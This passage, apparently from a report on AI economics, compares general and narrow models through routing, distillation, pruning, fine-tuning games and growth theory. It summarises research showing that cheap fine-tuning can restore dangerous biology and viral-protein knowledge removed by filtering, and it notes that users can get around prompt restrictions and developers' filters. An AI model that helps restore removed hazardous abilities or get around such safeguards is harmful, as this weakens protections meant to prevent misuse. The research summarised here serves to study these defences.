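A developer can also offer a general model in several sizes and use a router, a program that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), small and medium models match the leading ones at simple classification, information extraction and short question answering. They fall behind mainly on multi-step reasoning, ambiguous requests and unfamiliar specialist work. If a small model costs 1/25 as much as the large one and can take 80% of requests, and all requests are equally long, the bill falls to about 23% of the cost of using the large model for everything.

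The router has to recognize which requests are hard. Sharma and Mehta (2025), in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, propose letting a small model try first and calling a large one if the small model is uncertain or its output fails an automatic check. They would judge the system by its cost per successful task, since a cheap model that often fails may save no money. Their method suits filling in forms, where software can detect many errors, better than legal advice, where a wrong answer can look just like a right one.

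Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, tried something similar on a set of banking tasks. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model and, in one version, sent difficult cases to a larger model. The 7% figure leaves out the developers' time, and the method requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded.

### The case for small models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues that small models should do most of the work inside AI agents. The paper calls a model small if it can run fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, a standard that most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters met in 2025. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a job in many steps, often with the help of other software. Many of these steps are repetitive, such as choosing a tool or writing a command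 in a fixed format. A company that sends every step to a large general model pays for abilities that most steps do not use.

They write that serving a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters involves 10 to 30 times as much delay, energy and computation as serving one with 7 billion. They did not measure this but cite a survey and three web articles. Dividing the model sizes gives a similar range of 10 to 25. The gap in what users pay can be smaller. In the *LLMRank* figures, Llama-70B cost four to seven times as much as Mistral-7B on each of ten tests, although it is ten times the size.

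Belcak and colleagues also estimate what share of large-model calls could go to specialized small models instead in three openly available agent systems. They estimate 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% for Open Operator, which automates office workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates computer programs through the screen. They listed each system's uses of a large model and judged which were routine. The percentages are informed guesses, since the paper reports no count of calls and no trial with small models in place of the large one.

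Suppose the MetaGPT estimate is right and a small model can handle 60% of calls. If it costs one-twentieth as much as the large general model and all calls are equally long, using it for those calls cuts the bill by 57%. The saving is smaller if the routine calls are also the short ones, which seems likely. The large model still has to handle the other 40% of calls.

Belcak and colleagues state that the views in their paper are their own, but they invite replies at an NVIDIA address, and Sharma and Mehta attribute the position to the company. NVIDIA sells chips for models of every size, so it is not obvious which way a connection to the company would bias the paper. The paper's evidence does include NVIDIA's own small models and serving software.

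Sharma and Mehta also put the saving at 10 to 30 times, but this adds little independent support. They describe the values in their cost comparison table as representative and tell readers to fill in their own measurements.

Small models can be general, as are several that the paper praises, including Microsoft's Phi-3. Belcak and colleagues would specialize such models afterwards by fine-tuning them on 10,000 to 100,000 examples from an agent's own records, which they say takes only a few hours on a graphics chip. Their argument is therefore mainly against deploying large models, and it barely weakens the case for general pretraining.

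### Societies of specialists

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the large general model with "societies" of small models, each an expert in one field. A small general model would split each question into parts and send them to the right experts. To assess a new drug, for instance, it might consult one model for biochemistry and another for law. Belova and colleagues would train the experts on exercises generated from structured knowledge, such as databases of medical facts and the relations between them, because they think general text teaches reasoning poorly in most fields.

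They expect the energy per question to be orders of magnitude lower, since only the relevant experts run. That is plausible for a question within one field, but a question that needs several experts, and further exchanges to reconcile their answers, would use more energy. The proposal also multiplies the fixed costs, because somebody has to build and maintain the structured knowledge for every field. Routing questions between smaller and larger versions of one general model would save part of the energy without that expense.

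*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with auctions, offers some support for specialists. Its AI agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The winner pays its bid to the previous agent and keeps any reward from its own step. Agents that run out of money disappear, and successful ones produce modified copies of themselves.

In a test using questions about company finances, Qi and colleagues gave each specialist agent one of four tools, then added a generalist with all four. The number of generalists rose briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks but soon fell back to one, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. Qi and colleagues suggest that the specialists developed precise instructions for their own part of the work, whereas the generalist's instructions became long and diluted.

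However, all the agents used the same model and differed only in their instructions and tools, and the auction did not charge them for computing. The result suggests that dividing the work can improve a deployed system, but it provides no evidence that separately trained narrow models would be cheaper to run.

### When the general model is already paid for

In the worked example, a company with 20 tasks that has not yet built anything should choose narrow models if it expects more than 20 billion calls per task. Once it has spent $2,000m on a general model, it cannot recover that money, so only the remaining costs should affect its decision. For each task, these are $10m plus $3m per billion calls with the general model, and $150m plus $1m per billion calls with a narrow one. A narrow model therefore adds $140m in fixed costs and saves $2m per billion calls, which raises the threshold to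 70 billion calls per task.

At 30 billion calls per task, what the company has already built reverses the decision:

| What the company has already paid for | Remaining cost with the general model | Remaining cost with narrow models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4,000m | $3,600m |
| Training the general model | $2,000m | $3,600m |
| Training it and adapting it to all 20 tasks | $1,800m | $3,600m |

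This is an incumbency effect, since the general model keeps the work because it already exists. The company rightly ignores the $2,000m it has already spent, and the general model is still cheaper from now on. The decision is therefore not an example of the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of sticking with something only because one has paid for it. If the company has also paid for adaptation, the threshold rises to 75 billion calls.

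A similar effect can arise before the company has spent anything, if each task belongs to a different department and each department assumes that the company will train a general model for the others anyway. At 30 billion calls, a department compares $100m for using the general model with $180m for a narrow one, and chooses the general model. Because they decide separately, all 20 departments make this choice, although the company would save $400m if they all chose narrow models and it never trained the general one.

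Most companies rent a general model at a price that usually includes profit and some of the cost of training. If the developer charges $5 per thousand calls, a customer running its own narrow model saves $4 per thousand and should switch if it makes more than 35 billion calls. The developer can keep the customer by cutting its price. At $3, which only just covers the developer's running costs, the threshold returns to 70 billion calls. Customers therefore benefit fully from the incumbency effect only if competition pushes prices down to running costs.

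Routing raises the threshold much more. If a smaller version of the general model costs $1 per thousand calls and can handle 80% of them, the average running cost falls to $1.40 per thousand. A narrow model then saves only 40 cents per thousand calls and must handle 350 billion calls to recover its extra cost, even if the router and the smaller version cost nothing to make.

Even if the narrow model cost 15 cents per thousand calls to run, a twentieth as much as the general model, the threshold would fall only from 70 billion calls to 49 billion. The cost of creating the narrow model matters more. The case for small models is strongest when someone else has already paid for their pretraining. If a company can fine-tune an existing small model for $10m, the same as it would spend adapting the large one, it saves money from the first call.

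### Upkeep, obsolescence and falling prices

A company that runs its own models needs engineers to maintain them and enough chips to handle busy periods. Belcak and colleagues accept that calculations of running costs often omit these expenses, and that a specialized model's chips are harder to keep fully used. They consider the question open, though they expect better scheduling software and cheaper infrastructure to help. In the worked example, if upkeep costs $10m a year more for a narrow model than for an adapted general one, the narrow model needs at least 5 billion calls a year to pay for itself.

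AI agents may reduce the work that specialization takes. *ForgeSystem* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used agents to write software tailored to particular models and chips. Such software is worthwhile when its benefit exceeds the cost of building, checking and maintaining it. The tailored programs for generating text ran 1.21 times as fast on average as SGLang, a general-purpose program for serving models. But a developer can use the same method to run a large general model more cheaply, and the improvement is worth more when the model has more traffic.

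A better general model can also overtake a specialized one. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026), in *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟*, the Arabic version of a *Financial Times* column, describe how the legal AI company Harvey fine-tuned Kimi 2.6, an inexpensive Chinese model. The fine-tuned model matched the leading models on tests of legal work at one-eleventh of the cost. Days before Harvey's results appeared, however, Anthropic had released a new version of Opus, which retook the lead. Harvey's model was still far cheaper, so a law firm satisfied with its work had no need to switch.

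A specialized model may keep its advantage for longer if it is trained on private knowledge. The investment company Bridgewater worked with the AI company Thinking Machines to fine-tune a general Chinese model on how Bridgewater's investors approach problems. According to Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor, accuracy was just below 80% with written instructions alone, and fine-tuning raised it to 85%. The fine-tuned model made about 30% fewer errors than the leading models, at a fourteenth of the cost. A new general model will not have been trained on Bridgewater's private records, although AI companies hire experts to supply similar knowledge.

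The narrow model in the worked example needs about 5.8 billion calls a month to recover the $140m if it becomes obsolete after 12 months, or 1.9 billion if it lasts three years.

Falling prices make waiting more attractive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. One reason is that newer models need fewer tokens. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 solved about the same share with 5 million tokens, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI adds that small models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their ability.

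*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline than the 13-fold annual fall that Roodman and Bye found. Zhu tracked list prices across the market from January 2025 to July 2026, whereas Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest way to reach a given score. Adjusted for quality, the price per token fell by about 40% a year. Nearly all of this came from better models entering at similar prices, and the prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task fell, but he had too little data on tasks to test Roodman and Bye's result.

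Even if the general model's running cost fell by 40% a year, a narrow model with a fixed cost of $1 per thousand calls would lose its advantage early in the third year. The general model's cost would drop from $3 to $1.80 after one year and $1.08 after two. If the cost fell in yearly steps, the narrow model would need about 49 billion calls a year to recover the $140m before its advantage ended. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because better chips and software would also make the narrow model cheaper to run.

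A company gets these savings only if it keeps switching to new models that offer the same quality at a lower price. If it always uses the best model, its costs may rise instead. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running leading models on benchmarks has been growing 3- to 18-fold a year, even though the price of a fixed level of performance is falling.

### The analogy with processors

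General and specialized computer chips competed in a similar way. For decades, most computing ran on general-purpose processors (CPUs), even where a specialized chip would have been much faster. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2021) attribute this to the high fixed cost of a specialized chip, about $80m with the most advanced technology of 2018, and to the rapid improvement of CPUs. Buyers who waited could soon get a faster CPU instead. When CPU progress slowed from 48% a year to 8%, specialized chips became economical at much lower volumes.

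| Initial speed advantage of the specialized chip | Chips needed when CPUs improve 48% a year | Chips needed when CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

Large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft were among the first to adopt specialized chips, because they had enough work to justify the cost. Thompson and Spanuth expect applications to stay on general chips if their markets are small or their users cannot coordinate their demand. The departments in the worked example cannot coordinate theirs.

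If AI follows the same pattern, narrow models should become more widely used once general models stop improving quickly, starting with the tasks that have the most traffic. General models are still improving fast, so by this reasoning it is too early to switch most tasks to narrow models.

The analogy to chips is weakest on the cost of specializing. A developer can fine-tune a finished model in a few hours, but a chip designer cannot turn a finished CPU into a specialized chip that quickly. Specialization may therefore come much earlier in AI, and at much lower volumes. It also affects quality differently, because a specialized chip does the same calculation faster, while a narrow model may give a worse answer than a general one or fail when the task changes slightly.

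The most common specialized processor, the graphics chip or GPU, does fewer things than a CPU but can run almost any AI model. So the decline of the CPU did not give every task its own chip. A similar outcome in AI would be a few broad families of models, such as those for text or for proteins, rather than thousands of narrow ones.

### What companies use

Companies do not always buy the cheapest model that can do the work. *State of AI* (2026) analyzed 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, and found only a weak relation between price and use. Developers used both expensive models from OpenAI and Anthropic and cheap open models from DeepSeek and Qwen heavily. Some small models, including one with 7 billion parameters, cost a few cents per million tokens but attracted little traffic. The study attributes this to weaker performance,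 low visibility or a lack of integration with other software. It also suggests that businesses are not very sensitive to the price of leading models they trust.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. The 2026 version reports about the same gap. Open models nevertheless accounted for less than 30% of tokens, according to a passage from the 2025 version quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Both kinds are mostly general, so these figures show how much buyers will pay for quality, reliability or convenience but provide little evidence about breadth.

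Routing between models is less common than one might expect given the savings. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin 2025) found that many apps on OpenRouter use several models at once. But Demirer and colleagues found that most companies still do most of their work with one model, although a growing share use more than one. They interpret this as experimentation. They also found that no single model dominates every kind of use.

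If buyers often ignore a 90% discount, the extra running cost of a general model will not drive many of them to narrow systems. That supports the third premise in practice but weakens the fifth, that companies follow cost. The OpenRouter and Azure data also leave out an important group of narrow systems, the ones companies run on their own computers, such as a small model that sorts email.

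## Making narrow systems out of general ones

The fourth premise is that a firm keeps the savings from a shared model only if the system it deploys is itself general. In 1980 the economist David Teece rejected a similar inference about firms. He pointed out that even if two products cost less to make together than apart, it doesn't follow that one firm should make both.

### Sharing an input by contract

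Klein and Lien (2009), in *Diversification, Industry Structure, and Firm Strategy*, explain Teece's reasoning. Some inputs, such as trucks, are indivisible, so a firm that needs a truck only in the mornings has spare capacity in the afternoons. It could use that capacity to deliver a second product of its own, or it could rent the truck to another firm. If it rents the truck out, two specialized firms get the same saving as one firm that makes both products. They might do better, because a diversified firm is more complicated to run and tends to give its staff weaker incentives.

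On this view, firms combine when sharing by contract is too expensive, so production costs alone don't determine whether they do. Langlois (1993), in *Capabilities and Coherence in Firms and Markets*, describes two problems with contracts. One is repeated negotiation, which an employer avoids by hiring a secretary instead of agreeing on a price for every letter. The other is that once a firm has invested in something that works with only one supplier, that supplier can demand a larger share of the profits. Langlois thinks these problems come from change and uncertainty, and fade once production settles into a routine.

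Knowledge is especially hard to trade. Teece (2003), in *Towards an Economic Theory of the Multiproduct Firm* (first published in 1982), stresses that a firm's knowledge is often tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't write it down. A firm with such knowledge may find it easier to enter a new market than to sell that knowledge to the firms already there.

A base model avoids much of this difficulty because customers can use what it has learned without anyone explaining it to them. The developer can charge by the token or let customers download a copy. Cursor built its coding product on Kimi K2.5 without having to merge with Moonshot AI.

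A company that fine-tunes a rented model for legal work is still exposed to the developer's decisions, because its investment may not carry over to another model. The developer can raise its price, withdraw the model or start selling legal software itself. A downloaded copy protects the company from price rises and withdrawal, but not from competition. The developer takes a risk too, since customers can use a model's answers to train a rival. Because new models come out every few months, developers and customers are far from having a settled routine that would make such contracts easy.

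Renting a truck is different because the customer gets only temporary use of it, while a copy of a base model contains all of the model's abilities, including those the product will never use. Teece's argument is also about who makes the products, not how broad each product is. A company that licenses a base model can share in the savings whether it sells a general chatbot or a tool for checking invoices, but making a tool that can't do anything else takes technical work.

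Hasan and colleagues observe that companies can adapt a general model to one field fairly cheaply, whereas widening a specialized model often makes it lose what it had already learned. They expect the industry to divide into firms that build base models and firms that build applications on them, which is consistent with Teece's argument.

### The fine-tuning game

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, analyze how two such firms might divide the work and the revenue. A generalist, G, develops a technology to performance level α0, at a cost of φ0(α0). A specialist, D, then raises its performance in one field to α1, at a cost of φ1(α1; α0). The finished product earns revenue r(α1). G receives a share δ of this and D receives the rest, so their profits are

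U_G = δ r(α1) − φ0(α0)

U_D = (1 − δ) r(α1) − φ1(α1; α0)

The firms first agree on δ, then G invests, and then D invests. If they can't agree, neither earns anything.

Solving the game starts with D, which moves last. Suppose revenue equals performance and costs rise with the square of the improvement, so that φ0 = c0 × α0² and φ1 = c1 × (α1 − α0)². D improves the product until its share of another unit of revenue no longer covers the cost of that unit, which happens when α1 − α0 = (1 − δ)/(2c1). This amount does not depend on what G has done, so G can take it as given, and G's best choice is α0 = δ/(2c0).

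The following numbers are invented. Let c0 be 1/60 and c1 be 1/120, with money measured in millions of dollars. G then pays twice as much as D for an improvement of the same size.

| G's share of revenue | Performance after G invests | Performance after D invests | G's profit | D's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | $0m | $30m |
| One-third | 10 | 50 | $15m | $20m |
| Two-thirds | 20 | 40 | $20m | $10m |
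| All | 30 | 30 | $15m | $0m |

G earns more with two-thirds of the revenue than with all of it, because D does no work if it gets none. Laufer and colleagues compare this to Apple, which lets outside developers write software for the iPhone and shares the revenue with them.

The two firms earn the most in total, $35m, when G takes one-third. A single firm that chose both investments would earn $45m. The two firms earn $10m less because each pays the full cost of its own improvements but receives only part of the resulting revenue. In Teece's account, contracting costs of this kind can lead firms to merge.

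Sharing the base model among several fields creates economies of scope that can outweigh that loss, and separate firms can obtain them by contract. Suppose three specialists with the same costs each give G one-third of their revenue. An improvement to the general model now increases G's revenue from all three, so G raises α0 from 10 to 30. Each specialist adds 40, as before, and reaches 70 instead of 50. G's profit rises from $15m to $55m, and each specialist's rises from $20m to about $33m.

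In the general version of the game, specialists may face different costs and revenues. Laufer and colleagues show that each one becomes a contributor, which improves the technology before selling it, a free-rider, which sells it unchanged, or an abstainer, which stays out. For a specialist whose profit rises with investment up to some point and falls after that, the outcome depends mostly on its position before it has improved anything:

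| Its share of revenue covers the cost of entering the field | A small improvement would pay for itself | What the specialist does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Contributes |
| Yes | No | Free-rides |
| No | Yes | Contributes or abstains |
| No | No | Abstains |

Suppose G has raised performance to 20 and a specialist would keep one-third of the revenue, or about $6.7m. If entering the field costs $4m, the specialist will enter. Another unit of performance would earn it about $330,000, so if that unit costs $500,000, it will sell the model without improving it. If safety tests and official approval raise the cost of entry to $9m, and each unit of improvement still costs $500,000, the specialist will stay out.

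One general model can therefore support specialized products in some fields and an unmodified product in others, while most of the world's tasks are served by neither. The game simplifies the market by including only one generalist, so specialists cannot get better terms by threatening to use a rival's model. It also treats performance as a single number and ignores running costs, which are often the reason for making a product narrower.

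### A skill that networks learned only with broad training

Developers may have a reason besides cost to start from a general model. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found a narrow skill that small neural networks could learn from broad training but not from training on that skill alone.

Their task builds on the odd-or-even puzzles that Nam and colleagues studied. Each example is a string of ones and zeros. In the main experiment, 64 positions hold data and four more act as switches, each with its own set of four data positions. When one switch is on, the network has to determine whether its four positions contain an odd or even number of ones. When all four switches are on, the network has to do the same for all 16 of their positions together.

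Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on equal amounts of the four simple puzzles and the combined one. Of these, 27 learned the combined puzzle within two billion examples, most of them within about 200 million. They also trained 40 networks on the combined puzzle alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

The combined puzzle is hard to learn because a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions can still do no better than guess, since the last one can always change the answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the simple puzzles already has four odd-or-even answers, and only needs to work out whether they add up to an odd or even total. Michaud and colleagues think the successful networks did this, with the simple answers in one layer and the combination in the next.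 This fits the finding that networks with two hidden layers learned much faster than networks with one. Only 19 of the 40 networks with one hidden layer succeeded. But even these networks did better with broad training than without it, so combining the simple answers in a later layer can't be the whole explanation.

If real skills depend on one another in this way, some narrow systems will be very hard to train from scratch on their task alone. A model might have to learn to follow arguments before it can learn to find the flaw in a contract. Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and do not claim that most tasks resemble it. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

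The experiment also supports a more limited kind of broad training than general pretraining. The networks' broad training used four puzzles, all of which were parts of the target, and nothing in the result suggests that unrelated puzzles would have helped. A developer who knew which simpler skills a task required could train a model on those alone. For a task like reviewing contracts, nobody has a list of those skills, and general text may be the cheapest way to cover them.

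### Extracting a narrow model

A developer can try to make a narrow model from a general one by pruning it. Pruning removes parts of a network, such as individual neurons, and usually involves some further training to repair the damage. This is difficult because different skills can share neurons.

Skills often overlapped in the puzzle networks. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of puzzles, then removed as many neurons as they could while preserving the ability to solve one family's combined puzzle. After a little more training, the pruned networks often still had some ability to solve the other family's combined puzzle. The amount of overlap varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting values.

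The researchers separated the skills more cleanly by first training the network on the one they wanted, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons toward zero. They could then remove more neurons, and the unwanted skill did not come back at any level of pruning they tried.

They then compared ways of making narrow models in two more realistic settings. The first was recognizing handwritten even digits, where they measured how few neurons and how many training examples each method needed to reach 97% accuracy. Pruning a general digit-recognition model took fewer examples than distilling one or training from scratch, and only pruning worked consistently with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

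The other task was predicting Python code. For a given model size and amount of new data, pruning the language model Llama-3.2-1B and retraining it on Python gave much better results than training a new model from scratch. It also beat distilling a new model from a larger Llama. Michaud and colleagues describe this finding as tentative, partly because they did not tune the training settings for each model. The comparison also favors pruning because it counts only the new Python data, not the general pretraining the pruned model had already received. The distilled models started from random weights, so a company that distills into a small pretrained model would probably get better results than they did.

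After some retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing the ones that seemed least important for Python. Llama evidently has no separate set of Python neurons that a developer can keep while discarding the rest. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more success with attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, and finds that disabling particular heads damages particular abilities. But the paper aims to locate abilities, and removing them reliably is harder because they must stay gone after further training.

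Michaud and colleagues showed how to make small models that are good at one task, but they did not test whether their digit and Python models were bad at others. They also suggest that if a general model is a large collection of separate skills, a developer should be able to copy out the few that a product needs, but if its ability comes from something more like a single method of reasoning, an equally good narrow model may be hard to make at all.

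### Removing abilities, and how long the removal lasts

Other researchers take the opposite approach and try to leave one dangerous area out of an otherwise general model. Most of them want to make models safe to publish for download. Their results are useful here because they measure how easily a user can restore a missing ability.

Unlearning trains a finished model to lose an ability, but the loss does not last. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reviews a series of studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning restored what unlearning had removed. Rathi and Radford recommend removing the relevant text before pretraining instead. Filtering out whole documents misses a good deal because models can learn from fragments, as OpenAI's GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. They therefore filtered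 individual tokens.

The experiments tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while keeping related subjects such as biology. After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. After document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, while its scores in most other subjects hardly changed and its performance in biology fell slightly.

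Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained models against medical text during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary steps on filtered data, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. For models with about a billion parameters, this took the following amounts of text:

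| Method | Tokens of medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the removal about 20 times as durable as filtering documents alone, with little effect on general text, and the advantage grew with model size. Yet two million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, so anyone with a copy of the model and a modest collection of medical papers could undo the removal.

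In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered models withstood much more fine-tuning, up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology. The figures aren't directly comparable with Glarou and Jaggi's, because the studies used different subjects, models and definitions of recovery. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a fine-tuning run like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would still cost less than $100 if a suitable dataset already existed.

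In their own experiments, Maiwald and colleagues trained specialized protein models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at others, and the gap widened as the models grew. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model. A narrow model's specialty can thus include a dangerous area, and if that area is left out of training, adding it back may be cheap.

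A model trained without data on medicine or virology is still a general model. To make a translator by filtering, a developer would have to remove nearly everything except what translation needs, and much of what translation needs is general knowledge. Filtering is much better suited to removing a few specific abilities than to making a product that has only one.

### Distillation in the worked example

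In the worked example, adapting the general model costs $10m per task and running it costs $3 per thousand calls. Suppose the company can instead spend $15m distilling it into a small model that does the task equally well for $1 per thousand calls. Distillation costs $5m more and saves $2m per billion calls, so it is cheaper overall above 2.5 billion calls. A narrow model trained from scratch for $150m was cheaper than a general model the company already had only above 70 billion calls.

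For 20 tasks, including the $2,000m for training the general model where the company needs it, the totals are:

| Calls per task | General model, adapted | Narrow models, distilled | Narrow models, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $2,260m | $2,320m | $3,020m |
| 2.5 billion | $2,350m | $2,350m | $3,050m |
| 20 billion | $3,400m | $2,700m | $3,400m |
| 30 billion | $4,000m | $2,900m | $3,600m |

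Distilled models beat the adapted general model at high volumes, so the fourth premise is false as stated. The company keeps the savings from sharing one model while deploying only narrow systems.

But distillation also strengthens the case for building the general model. Without distillation, a company expecting 30 billion calls per task would have trained 20 narrow models and no general one. Training the general model first and distilling it saves the company $700m. The saving is the same at any volume, because distilled models cost the same to run as narrow models trained from scratch. With 15 or more tasks, training from scratch is never the cheapest choice.

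Twenty separate companies with one task each could reach the same result by contract. Each would pay up to $135m for the right to distill the general model, because at that price the license and the distillation together cost $150m, the same as training from scratch. The developer needs $100m from each company to cover its $2,000m cost. Any price between $100m and $135m leaves everyone better off, and they would bargain over the exact figure. With only 14 customers, the developer could collect at most $1,890m, which is less than its cost, so nobody would build the model.

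The 2.5 billion threshold applies only if the small model handles every call itself. If it has to pass a tenth of its calls to the general model, the company must pay for adaptation as well as distillation, and the average running cost rises to $1.30 per thousand calls. Distillation then saves money only above about 9 billion calls. If the company distills a new version every year, it has to reach the threshold every year. Even so, many popular products could exceed it, and a task with little traffic can stay on the adapted general model.

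### Three products that look narrow

A bank can set up a general chatbot with instructions to discuss only mortgages, and an ordinary customer will find it narrow enough. But the model itself is unchanged, and the bank still pays to run all of it. *CAP* (2026) describes carefully chosen prompts that stop a model from revealing a given kind of knowledge, and they worked even on closed models such as GPT-4.1. Other prompt-based methods still exposed the knowledge. Anyone who can remove the instructions gets the whole model back, and a determined user may get around them. According to Rathi and Radford, people have found ways to trick even leading developers' filters with little effort.

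A small translator distilled from a general model can more reasonably be called narrow. It may be too small to retain much of the general model's knowledge, and if it is trained only on translations, it gets no training in writing computer programs. But if the developer started with a small general model, the translator may keep many of that model's abilities, as Michaud and colleagues' pruned networks sometimes did. Good translation also requires some knowledge of the text's subject. To be sure that the translator is narrow, a buyer would have to test it on other tasks, and then measure how much fine-tuning it needs to do them well. Few developers have a commercial reason to run the second test, because customers who want translations don't care what else the model could learn.

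Suppose the translator passes both tests, but the company that made it keeps the general model on its own computers. The product is narrow, and customers can't recover abilities it never had. The company can still use the general model for its own work or offer it to selected customers, and income from the translator helps pay for the next general model. Some researchers are trying to build this division into the model itself. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into particular experts of a mixture-of-experts model, so that the developer can remove those experts. Maiwald and colleagues note that such methods can yield two models from one training run, with the full version perhaps reserved for trusted users.

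## Growth requirements as a rival explanation

A company that sells only a translator may still want a general model, because distilling one can be the cheapest way to make a good translator. Some writers expect general AI for a different reason. They argue that the largest economic gains will come only when machines can do nearly every kind of work, so the pursuit of growth will lead people to build such machines. Both explanations lead to similar predictions. Matthew Barnett, whose trillion-dollar example illustrated the cost argument, has also argued that broad automation is important.

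### Why the last tasks matter most

Suppose a product takes ten hours of work, divided among tasks that are all necessary, and AI learns to do nine of those hours of work instantly and for free. Each product still needs an hour of human work, so the same workforce can make at most ten times as much. Further improving AI at the automated tasks would not raise output, but automating half of the remaining hour would double it.

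Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this idea to a whole economy. They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so doing more of one task only partly makes up for a shortage of another. This leads to what the economist William Baumol called "cost disease". As the products of fast-improving industries become cheaper, those industries shrink as a share of the economy, and spending shifts to slow-improving ones. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. People end up with almost no tasks, but growth stays steady and labor still earns about two-thirds of national income, because the remaining human tasks are scarce and expensive.

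Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, looked for this pattern in American data. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, private businesses would have lost 87% of their growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) between 1950 and 2023. Better machines for the old tasks would have added little on their own. The figures are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks were automated and when.

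In their simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, the simulated economy's income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last human tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise concludes that growth cannot accelerate until the vast majority of these "weak links" are gone.

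The gain from partial automation depends on how well tasks substitute for one another. Let s be the share of spending that goes to the tasks AI takes over, and σ the elasticity of substitution. If AI supplies unlimited amounts of those tasks and the output of all other tasks stays the same, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones calculates that replacing all cognitive labor, about half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. That figure corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between inputs (σ) of 0.2. With a σ of 0.5, output would double.

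| Share of work automated | Increase in output in the ten-hour example | Increase in output by the formula, with σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.19 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.78 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 3.16 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

The columns differ so much because the ten-hour example assumes that everyone whose work disappears moves to the remaining tasks, while the formula assumes that nobody does. (If workers move and automated work can also partly substitute for the remaining tasks, 90% automation could yield more than a tenfold gain.) Under either assumption, the last few percent of tasks matter far more than the first few. Unlimited productivity in today's software tasks would add only about 2% to GDP, according to Balsinde's (2026) summary of a seminar on Jones and Tonetti's work.

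### The case for broad automation

*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 Epoch AI article by Barnett and Ege Erdil, argues that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary work, and not mainly from speeding up research, as is popularly believed. They estimate that research and development accounts for only about 20% of the growth in American labor productivity since 1988, and that a 1% increase in labor raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. A firm that makes a discovery also captures only part of its value, because other firms benefit too. They therefore advise AI companies that models able to do office work competently will be more profitable than models that excel at science.

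They also argue that AI will need broad abilities even to take over research. They judged that abstract reasoning was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform. Others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or planning studies. An AI system that could do the whole job could probably do most other jobs as well, so they expect ordinary work to be automated before research.

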